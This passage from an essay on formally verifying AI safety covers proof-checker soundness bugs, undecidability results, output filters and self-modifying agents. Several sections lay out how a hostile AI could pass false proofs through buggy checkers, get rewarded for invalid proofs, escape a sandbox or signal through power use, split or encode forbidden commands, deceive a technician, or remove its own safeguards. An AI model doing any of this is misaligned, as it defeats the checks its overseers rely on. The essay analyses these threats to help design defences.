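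But a proof checker is better than people at one part of the social process, checking the formal steps. Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and quotes the mathematician William Thurston's remark that people are poor at checking formal correctness but good at noticing where an argument might be weak. If a sound checker handles the formal steps, people still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, but not all 13 million lines.

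Even the definitions behind a formal theorem can take a lot of reading. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is among the longest in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly, since a wrongly stated theorem would probably be false and have no proof. That is reasonable for a famous theorem that mathematicians already believe, but less reassuring for a safety specification, where a mistake can readily make the statement easier to prove.

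The software researcher Alperen Keles sees the same problem in engineering. When people heard that the CompCert compiler or the seL4 kernel had been proved correct, they trusted that the proof covered something worthwhile, because peer reviewers had examined the work, other researchers had built on it and the authors had reputations to lose. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, guesses that AI has since increased the volume of "formally verified" software about a thousandfold. Reviewers can't keep up with that volume, so Keles wants every such announcement to list what its authors proved and what they assumed.

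In an exchange with Makarius, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, recommended writing proofs that both people and machines can read, to complement separate checkers. This is closer to what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind. It could work for the central argument of a safety proof, perhaps a page of invariants like the tank's v(n) ≤ 100, but hardly for the millions of lines underneath.

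Larger proofs are also harder to check mechanically. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he could compile it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura, who created Lean, says the current method of rechecking proofs with independent checkers does not scale to the largest projects.

### Checking a proof from a stranger

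The strictest procedure in Lean's manual uses a program called *comparator*. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes how it works:

1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file and lists the axioms that a proof may use.
2. Comparator builds the stranger's proof in a sandbox, which keeps any malicious code away from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the result as plain data, and confirms that the theorem and every definition it relies on match the user's.
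4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. Lean's *kernel*, the small core that does the actual proof checking, goes through the proof again. The user can add a second kernel called nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently in another language.

The user still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system, the hardware and at least one of the kernels. If the user's file leaves a definition for the stranger to fill in, comparator can't verify that the stranger did so honestly, so its developers require a further check, possibly by a person.

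### Bugs in proof checkers

Soundness bugs are an old problem. In 2013, users of Coq, now called Rocq, derived a contradiction by combining an error in how its kernel treated recursive definitions with one of the axioms that Lean treats as standard. The developers tightened the kernel's rules. *Coq Coq Correct!*, a 2020 paper by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, reported an average of about one critical bug a year in Coq. They considered the underlying theory very reliable and the program that implements it less reliable.

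In 2026 AI made such bugs much easier to find. On 22 July Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, that bug did not affect people who used comparator. Six days later the developers fixed the bug behind the bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that one did affect comparator users.

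The same disproof fooled an independent checker, a slightly outdated version of nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that nanoda's developers had fixed the relevant error only a week before the report about Lean. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had ported that part of Lean's code. Ramana Kumar, who produced the disproof with AI assistance, believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

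A researcher at OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* acknowledges that one could also have let a false proof past comparator, but nanoda caught it. The September release fixed three more soundness problems that adversarial testing with AI had found, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*.

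Bugs in Lean seem to have done little practical harm. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to. His work puts him in a good position to hear of such attempts, though he might not hear of a successful one.

### A checker with its own proof

Lean's developers responded partly by adding more checkers, and by December 2026 their public collection contained 36. They also wanted a checker that came with a proof of its own soundness. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote both the checker, called *con-leche*, and its proof, under heavy supervision from Breitner. Con-leche reached users in October, and people used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared that month.

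According to the theorem about con-leche, everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of "False". The proof relies on the outside premise that the set theory is consistent, as we would expect from Gödel's second theorem. Lean's official kernel, whose bugs had prompted the project, checked the proof. This seemingly circular arrangement is predictable from Yampolskiy's regress, but con-leche could be unsound despite its proof only if the official kernel had a bug that affected this particular proof. Other checkers can verify the proof too.

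The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives good reason to worry about this layer. It describes how a programmer tested a proven-correct compression program and found a memory error in the Lean software that runs the program.

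### When the prover is hostile

A bug in a proof checker can do no harm for years and then become dangerous when a capable AI writes the proofs. Suppose the bug affects one in a trillion of the proofs that people might naturally write. A mathematician who writes 1,000 proofs will almost certainly never come across it. An AI that is looking for the bug doesn't write proofs at random, so the danger depends only on whether the bug exists and the AI can find it.

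The AI's aims also matter. Someone who wants to prove a true theorem has no use for a bug in the checker. But if an AI wants approval for a system that violates its specification, no valid proof exists, and exploiting a flaw in the checker may be its best chance. Training could encourage the same behaviour without hostile intent, because an AI rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for invalid proofs that the checker accepts.

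Experts disagree about how likely this is to go unnoticed. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two of them bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result would pass comparator and survive expert attention for at least 48 hours.

The defenders have some advantages. A kernel is small and fixed, and they can search it for bugs with their own AIs before anyone relies on it. They can require several checkers to agree, and recheck the proof after each bug fix. They can also use a weaker logic for safety proofs, which leaves less to implement and less to trust. None of this helps much if the AI has already acted on a false certificate, so a proof from a possibly hostile superintelligence deserves a much more thorough check than one from a colleague, and a delay before anyone relies on it.

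### Axioms compared with assumptions

The risk that a safety proof fails because a standard axiom is inconsistent is probably tiny. Mathematicians have scrutinized the axioms for decades without finding an inconsistency, and proving a typical safety property requires only the weakest of them. Bugs in checkers are a larger risk, as events in the summer of 2026 showed, but people can find and fix them, then recheck the proofs.

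Empirical assumptions are much more likely to fail than axioms, and seL4's advice to worry about the hardware first reflects the same view. Sensors wear out and people make mistakes, even if the assumptions about them have often held before. A superintelligence could also make an assumption false on purpose, for instance by overheating the tank's sensor or deceiving the technician who maintains it, but it cannot make a consistent set of axioms inconsistent.

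## Do undecidability theorems rule out verifying a superintelligence?

Several papers argue that even with a sound proof checker and reliable axioms, people have no way of finding out whether a given AI is safe. They base this on theorems about the limits of what computers can work out. The theorems are correct, but they only rule out a perfect safety test that works on every program. A safety proof may still be possible for one AI that people designed with a proof in mind.

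### The halting problem

Some programs halt, such as one that counts down from 10 to 0, and others run forever, such as one that keeps counting up from 10. The *halting problem* is to find an algorithm that always correctly determines, for any program P and any input x, whether P halts on x. Running P isn't enough, because a program still running after a billion steps might halt on the next one.

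Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. The problem is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. To see why, suppose that someone had such an algorithm, H. They could use it to write a program D, which takes the code of any program P and does the following:

1. D uses H to predict whether P would halt if it received its own code as input.
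2. If H predicts that P would halt, D runs forever. Otherwise D halts.

When D runs on its own code, it runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H can exist.

### From halting to safety

Suppose that a program must never emit a certain forbidden output, such as a command that opens the water tank's valve and leaves it open. A perfect safety decider would take any program and always answer correctly whether it is safe in this sense. To show that this is impossible, take any program P and input x, and write a new program Q:

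1. Q runs P on x in a sandbox, so that nothing P does can reach the valve.
2. If P halts, Q emits the forbidden output.

If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second step. So Q is safe exactly when P never halts on x. Anyone with a perfect safety decider could apply it to Q to learn whether P halts on x, for any P and x. That would solve the halting problem, so no perfect safety decider can exist.

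The proof applies to any decider that follows an algorithm, so a superintelligence running on a computer could not decide every case either.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about a program's behaviour. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, not on how its code is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. According to Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

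The proof resembles the one about Q. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks a given property. Some other program G must have it, because the property is non-trivial. Given any P and x, we can write a program that receives an input y, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then runs G on y. If P halts on x, the new program behaves exactly like G and has the property. If P doesn't halt on x, the new program runs forever on every input and lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever does have the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

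Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which is easy to check. Some properties of the code guarantee good behaviour. For instance, a program with no output command cannot emit a forbidden output. A verifier that certifies only such programs is sound, although it rejects many safe ones.

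### "Superintelligence cannot be contained"

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known application of these theorems to AI. It describes a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world. To contain the machine, people would need an algorithm Harm(R, D), which decides whether running R on D would harm humans, and an algorithm Control(R, D), which runs R on D only if doing so wouldn't harm them.

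The proof that no algorithm can compute Harm uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then harms humans. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem.

A single program can make Harm undecidable if it can run every other program. The proof uses one fixed program, HaltHarm, and varies only its input, so the usual reply that undecidability concerns all programs, not any particular one, is not enough. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run every other program, that its inputs may include any program, and that one of its available operations harms humans.

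But someone who wants to verify a fixed program before switching it on only has to determine whether any input would make it do harm. Some inputs obviously would make HaltHarm do harm, so an engineer would reject it, even though nobody can build a Control that lets it run on all of the harmless inputs and none of the harmful ones.

The ability to run every program does not make safety undecidable either. A machine that runs whatever program it receives, and prints "done" if the program halts, can carry out any computation, but it clearly never opens the valve.

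Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express every algorithm, and would take the whole state of the world as input. The inputs are a serious problem, since a proof about effects on the world needs a model of the world. The argument about languages is weaker, because researchers have proved properties of seL4 even though most of it is written in C, a general-purpose language in which one could also write HaltHarm.

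They also concede that approximate solutions are possible, but with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". However, a sound verifier errs only by rejecting safe programs, so it never approves an unsafe one if the model is accurate.

To show how hard such questions are in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues discuss *busy beavers*, which are programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before they halt. They note that about 40 machines with only five states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled whether each five-state machine halts, with a proof checked in Coq, even though the general problem is undecidable.

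### One program or all programs

Many people heard about the result from press releases such as the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which draws an analogy with mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, people can prove things about a particular program, especially one written to be verified. Omohundro has also argued that engineers don't need to verify general software because they can design their systems for verification.

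CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. People with pencil and paper can also carry out any algorithm, but they have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

I think CSER goes too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, and after decades of work mathematicians still don't know whether such a search would ever end. An AI that does mathematics might start searches like this all the time. Its engineers can't predict which searches will finish, but they can give each one a time limit.

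CSER grants that an AI's consequences may still be unpredictable in practice. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) goes further and argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if this is true, it does not make verification impossible. The proof that the tank will hold no more than 100 litres doesn't require predicting how much water it will hold at noon tomorrow, which nobody can do because that depends on how much people use.

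### Does it help that real computers are finite?

Turing's theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have only finitely many states. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AIs but decidable for AIs that always halt.

Their main example is a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations on inputs of L bits. In principle, one could run it on all 2^L inputs and check every output, but like listing every state of a computer, this is infeasible except in the smallest cases.

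Without the limit on input length, safety is undecidable even for programs that always halt. Suppose a program R takes a whole number n as input, runs P on x for n steps, and emits the forbidden output if P has halted by then. R halts on every input, but it is safe exactly when P never halts on x, so a general method for deciding whether such programs are safe would also solve the halting problem.

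An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), notes that loops can also remove the guarantee that a system halts. A language model takes a fixed number of steps to produce each piece of text, but it might never produce the marker that ends its answer, and an agent might call the model indefinitely. A counter that stops the system after a set number of steps restores the guarantee. Melo and colleagues say that this only makes alignment decidable, and that the system can still be misaligned.

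Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps with only one system at a time. His argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. First-order logic is the standard formal language for statements with phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M as a grid, with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. The sentence specifies the starting row, requires each later row to follow from the one before, and requires M to halt. A finite grid can satisfy this sentence if and only if M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. If an algorithm could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures,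 one could solve the halting problem by running M alongside that algorithm until either M halted or the negation appeared on the list.

In Gumbau Mezquita's application, the finite structures are possible configurations of an AI's hardware and surroundings. He accepts that an exhaustive search could verify any single fixed configuration, though in the worst case it would take far too long. What he rules out is an algorithm that decides, for every specification, whether it holds in all finite configurations. He thinks that a general AI needs this broader guarantee because it might modify itself into any of them. (Self-modification raises further problems of its own.)

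People can still prove particular statements about all finite configurations, as they do when they prove that a sorting program works for lists of any length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem only means that no algorithm will find a proof of every true statement of this kind.

### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) considers verifiers that also have to be fast. It defines an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs, and an alignment objective as a function that gives each system a score between 0 and 1. A system is aligned if its score is high enough. The verifier must be sound and complete for a whole class of systems, over every possible input, and must run in time polynomial in the system's size. Agarwal argues that no verifier can meet all three requirements, although any two are achievable together.

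Part of the case against formal verification rests on Rice's theorem and on results about how much computation it takes to verify neural networks. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and numerical precision are limited. For these models, the obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires.

The paper's other argument is that testing a system on finitely many inputs may not provide enough evidence to verify it. Suppose a system receives a number between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if its threshold is at most a cutoff of 0.05. A verifier that tries the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same results from a system with a threshold of 0.04, which is aligned, and one with a threshold of 0.06, which is not. To be sound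 it must reject both, so it is not complete. More queries can shrink the range of aligned systems it wrongly rejects, but no finite number eliminates that range for every cutoff. For any n inputs, there is a cutoff that makes the verifier wrongly reject every aligned system in a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

This is a good argument about testing, but a verifier can also read the code. If the code contains the threshold 0.04, the verifier can certify the system without trying any inputs. Agarwal's proof assumes that two systems that behave identically on the tested inputs must get the same verdict, which is true only if the verifier treats them as black boxes.

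The paper's own experiment used a verifier that isn't limited in this way. It calculates bounds on a neural network's output from the network's parameters, and certified a small network over 49 per cent of the intended region. Even that part contains infinitely many points, which no finite set of tests could cover.

Under standard assumptions, the amount of computation verification requires is enough to make the three requirements conflict, even without the argument about evidence. For a dangerous AI, completeness is the obvious requirement to give up. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which requirement it relaxes and what the remaining guarantee covers. This seems like good advice even if one rejects the claim in the paper's title.

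### An AI that never makes a false claim

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under unusual definitions of these words. An AI is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it is always allowed to answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

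The simplest version of their proof concerns an AI called A, which always gives an answer when someone asks it whether a program halts. They construct a program G that contains A:

1. G asks A whether G halts.
2. If A answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise G halts.

If A answered yes, its answer would be false. So if A is safe, it never answers yes, and G halts. A person who assumes that A is safe can conclude from this that G halts, but A can never say so. Improving A to handle G doesn't help, because the same construction gives a new G for the improved AI.

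The theorem applies to every AI system, but for each one it covers only certain problems built from that system. Unlike the basic halting problem, it also has a version for finite computations. For any time limit T, there is a program that provably does not halt within T steps, but a safe system A cannot establish this in much less than T steps. People who trust A can prove it in a few lines.

None of this shows that a superintelligence can't be safe, or that people can't verify that it is. The human's proof in fact assumes that A is safe. An AI that always answers "don't know" is useless but provably safe by this definition.

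People have similar blind spots. Nobody can truthfully answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this question?", although a bystander may be able to say correctly whether they will. An AI with such a blind spot could still be a superintelligence in the usual sense. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their result concerns worst cases and strict definitions.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to show that a verifier must fail even when judging a single action. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan considers records that contain an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow. He proves that if n is large enough, a fixed sound formal system cannot prove that any particular record both complies with the policy and has complexity greater than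 n. If it could, a short program could search for the first such proof and print its record, so the record's complexity would be less than n.

Hasan concludes that any fixed verifier must miss some compliant records. This doesn't follow, because the unprovable claim is about a record's complexity, and the verifier only has to prove compliance. If the policy is that no payment may exceed £100, anyone can check a record by comparing the payment with the limit, however complex the rest of the record is. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each record instead, but that would not help if a record's compliance had no proof.

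### A filter that works on any program

Some safety properties are provable for a system that contains a completely unknown program. Let R be any program, perhaps a superintelligent one, and wrap it in a filter F that works as follows:

1. F runs R in a sandbox, so that R's output can go only to F.
2. If R produces an output, F compares it with the forbidden output.
3. If they match, F emits nothing. Otherwise F passes R's output on.

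F never emits the forbidden output, because it checks that each output is different from the forbidden one before emitting it. If R runs forever without producing an output, F emits nothing. The proof doesn't depend on what R does, so nobody has to understand R or predict whether it halts.

We can even put Q in the filter. There may be no way to find out whether Q is safe, but the combination of F and Q is safe. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the combination is a different program from Q, and its designers chose it to make the proof easy.

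The filter also makes a verifier's incompleteness less limiting. If R is safe, the filter never blocks anything, so the filtered version gives the same outputs as R. Every program that never emits the forbidden output therefore has an equivalent program with a simple proof of safety. An AI behind the filter can carry out any computation and report any result except the forbidden one, so this property doesn't involve the tradeoff between certified safety and generality that Gumbau Mezquita argues for.

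Melo and colleagues propose a more general version, in which a *judge function* checks each input and output. If it rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default. This works for any AI that halts, as long as the judge function also halts.

The tank's owner could use the same idea. A superintelligent controller may send any command, but a small interlock opens the valve only when the sensor reads 95 litres or less. The earlier induction proof then works for every possible controller.

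### What the filter's proof leaves out

The proof assumes that R can affect the outside world only through the filter. If R finds a bug in the sandbox, or can send signals by changing how much power the computer uses, the proof no longer guarantees safety.

The filter also blocks only what its designers have forbidden. R could split the command to open the valve into two halves, neither of which is on the list, or send it in a code that another machine can decode. It could also send the technician a convincing message that the tank needs flushing. To block outputs like these, the judge function would have to assess their effects on the world, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Even a precise definition might not be enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites recent work identifying settings where filtering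 an AI's outputs is computationally intractable.

Undecidability returns if the outputs are programs that people will run elsewhere. The filter would have to judge whether each program ever does something forbidden, and one of those programs could be Q. So no filter can block every unsafe program without also blocking some safe ones. But the designers can have the filter accept only proof-carrying code. If the AI can't prove that a safe program is safe, it can often wrap the program in a filter and prove that the wrapped program is safe.

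The proof doesn't cover usefulness either, since R might produce nothing but forbidden outputs.

### Which conclusions survive

These theorems do not imply that people can never verify or contain a superintelligence. That claim would require an argument that every superintelligent program, however people designed it, lacks a proof of safety, and none of these papers provides such an argument. The claim is false within the model for simple properties of outputs, since the filter's proof covers superintelligent programs too. Even Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, accepts that worst-case results do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

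The theorems are a much bigger problem for anyone who plans to build a superintelligence first and verify it afterwards. No algorithm is guaranteed to give the right answer for whatever program the developers end up with. A sound verifier might run for a year and then report "not shown", and the developers would not know whether their AI was dangerous or merely hard to analyse. They could put it behind a filter, but that would block only the harms a filter can recognise. To prove anything more, they might have to redesign the AI when competitors may be ready to release one without a proof.

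## Can a system that rewrites itself prove that its successor is safe?

A proof about a program covers only the version that its model describes. Suppose a proof shows that the tank's controller never overfills the tank, and the controller then rewrites itself to open the valve at readings up to 97 instead of 95. The old proof is still valid, but it concerns a program that no longer runs, and the tank can now reach 102 litres.

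Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a safe initial design is not enough for a highly intelligent AI. Its developers must also ensure that it won't be motivated to remove its safeguards by modifying itself or manipulating people. Small risks also add up over many changes, just as small errors in a world model do over many steps.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the change will raise its expected utility. Practical systems are less strict. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe recent coding agents that edit their own code and favour changes that score well on software benchmarks.

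An AI can't check a smarter successor by working out everything it will do, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be just as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the *Vingean principle* in a paper introduced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015). The AI therefore has to reason about its successor abstractly, for example by showing that the successor acts only on valid proofs. But it runs into difficulty when it tries to conclude that those proofs are right.

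### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. Write □φ for "T proves φ". This is itself a statement about whole numbers, because a number can encode a proof. Anyone who trusts T believes □φ → φ for every φ, meaning that if T proves a statement, the statement is true. One might expect T to prove this as well, but in 1955 Martin Löb showed that it can do so only where it is no help:

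If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T proves anyway.

The argument relies on three facts. If T proves φ, it also proves □φ. T can prove that its theorems include whatever follows from them. And T can prove that □φ implies □□φ. The argument also uses a self-referential sentence L, which T proves to be equivalent to "□L → φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ:

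1. By the definition of L, T proves that L and □L together imply φ.
2. T can also prove that it has such a proof, so it proves that □L and □□L together imply □φ.
3. Since □L implies □□L, T proves □L → □φ.
4. Combining this with the supposition, T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", this gives Gödel's second theorem.

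### The obstacle to self-trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying AI in 2013. Suppose that a tank controller A reasons in T, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. A considers replacing itself with B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. By reading B's code, A can prove:

B takes action a → □Safe(a)

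Before handing over the tank, A wants to prove something slightly different:

B takes action a → Safe(a)

Suppose system A must prove that its successor B is safe, and B takes an action only after proving in a theory T that the action is safe. If A also reasons in T, it needs to prove □Safe(a) → Safe(a), which means that if T proves action a is safe, then a is safe. A can't foresee which actions B will take, so it needs this implication for all of them. By Löb's theorem, T proves the implication only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved □φ → φ for every statement φ, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and B could "prove" that any action was safe.

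B's reasoning may be perfectly good. By this route, A could not even approve an exact copy of itself.

The same problem arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent when agents can form self-referential sentences. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency. Any such logic has to weaken one of the rules behind Löb's theorem, restrict self-reference or give up some self-trust.

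### A chain that runs down

A theory can still prove that a weaker theory is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. The fifth successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve another in this series.

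Starting with a stronger theory only delays the point at which the theories run out. An agent could even start with all of the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on combined, but its successor would have to use a particular one, perhaps T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and each later successor would have to use a lower one. Mathematicians can extend the series past infinity, but every descending path through it is still finite.

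Each successor is also worse at mathematics, although a self-improving AI is meant to become more capable. In one mathematical game, for example, a player cuts heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones. T₁ can prove that the player always wins eventually, but T₀ can't.

### Theories that avoid the countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two ways to continue the chain of successors indefinitely. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes the result as an infinite sequence of agents, each able to justify activating the next, with none falling below a set level of deductive power.

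The first method uses a sequence of theories U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, all of which include ordinary arithmetic. Each theory Uₙ has an extra axiom: if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then everything that Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. Anyone can check this condition for a given n by calculation, and it holds for every n if set theory is consistent. Löb's theorem does not rule out these theories because they can't prove that the condition holds for every n. However, U₀ proves that the condition eventually fails, so an AI that used this method would be certain that set theory is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false.

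The second method, *parametric polymorphism*, adds a symbol k for a whole number whose value the theory leaves open. If k is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about k, then the same statement is true of k − 1. So when a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. The predecessor and successor use the same theory, and people can choose k to be as large as they like. But the theory can't prove that k is greater than 0, and it is unclear what k would mean to an AI that had to plan with it. Fallenstein and Soares, who published work on this method in 2014, thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but regarded proofs as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

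*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent must already believe, outside its logic, that its logic is sound, because otherwise it could not act on its own conclusions. The agent can apply the same belief to a proof from anyone else, which would remove the obstacle. This describes well how people use proofs, but it doesn't quite work for a machine. If the machine can use the belief in its reasoning, it is reasoning in a theory stronger than T, which consists of T plus the belief that T is sound. It can then trust a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the stronger theory, so it is back on the descending chain.

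### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns statements that a theory proves outright, so an agent might do better if it were slightly unsure of itself. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a theory can assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. If the probability P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the theory assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. For example, the theory can give the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than 0.5" a probability of exactly 0.5, without settling which side of 0.5 that probability falls on.

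The drawback is that the theory's statements about its own probabilities are accurate only to within an arbitrarily small margin. The proof also shows that a suitable assignment exists without giving an algorithm for computing one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff noted that nobody had yet designed an agent that could use this approach.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an algorithm for *logical induction* and compares an agent's beliefs to prices on a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is like a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. Its prices must eventually reflect any pattern that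 an efficient algorithm could detect, because otherwise a trader could exploit the pattern forever.

A logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs in roughly the way that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer original paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives the example of an inductor that currently gives a sentence φ a low probability. Given that it will later assign φ a probability above 95 per cent, its probability for φ is at least 95 per cent. Self-referential sentences don't break this, because the theorem uses slightly imprecise information about the inductor's later probabilities.

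The guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly beliefs improve are poor, that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and that it doesn't make decisions. The poor bounds are a severe limitation for safety, since an agent could approve a catastrophic successor on its tenth update and still satisfy every theorem about the limit. The result also concerns an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs, not its trust in a redesigned program that may have different goals.

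### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita considers whether an outside algorithm could predict how a self-modification affects safety. He represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns the code x of one version into the code Φ(x) of the next. He proves that for certain rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether Φ(x) has the same status, safe or unsafe, as x. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having a successor with the same status.

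Gumbau Mezquita's own example undercuts his inference that even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell them whether its next version will be. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, and an algorithm can predict this correctly by answering "unsafe" every time.

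But the inference is correct for other systems. Suppose a harmless program rewrites itself into Q, the program from the halting-problem argument that emits a forbidden output only if some arbitrary program P halts. The original program is safe whatever P is, but an algorithm that could always tell whether Q is safe would solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about towers of AIs that supervise each other assumes that the supervisors rewrite themselves too, so no algorithm can certify in advance that even the one at the top will remain reliable. He presents this as an objection to proposals such as debate between AIs. He argues that a weaker supervisor fails because it observes the AI's behaviour on only some inputs, so it misses changes in how the AI behaves on the others.

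A proof checker doesn't have the weaknesses of rewriting itself or sampling behaviour. It doesn't need to sample because the proof it checks can cover every input.

### A checker outside the system

The most practical response to all of these results is to keep a fixed checker outside the AI and require a new proof for each change, which applies the idea of proof-carrying code to updates. The current version keeps running until the checker accepts a proof in T that the new version satisfies the specification.

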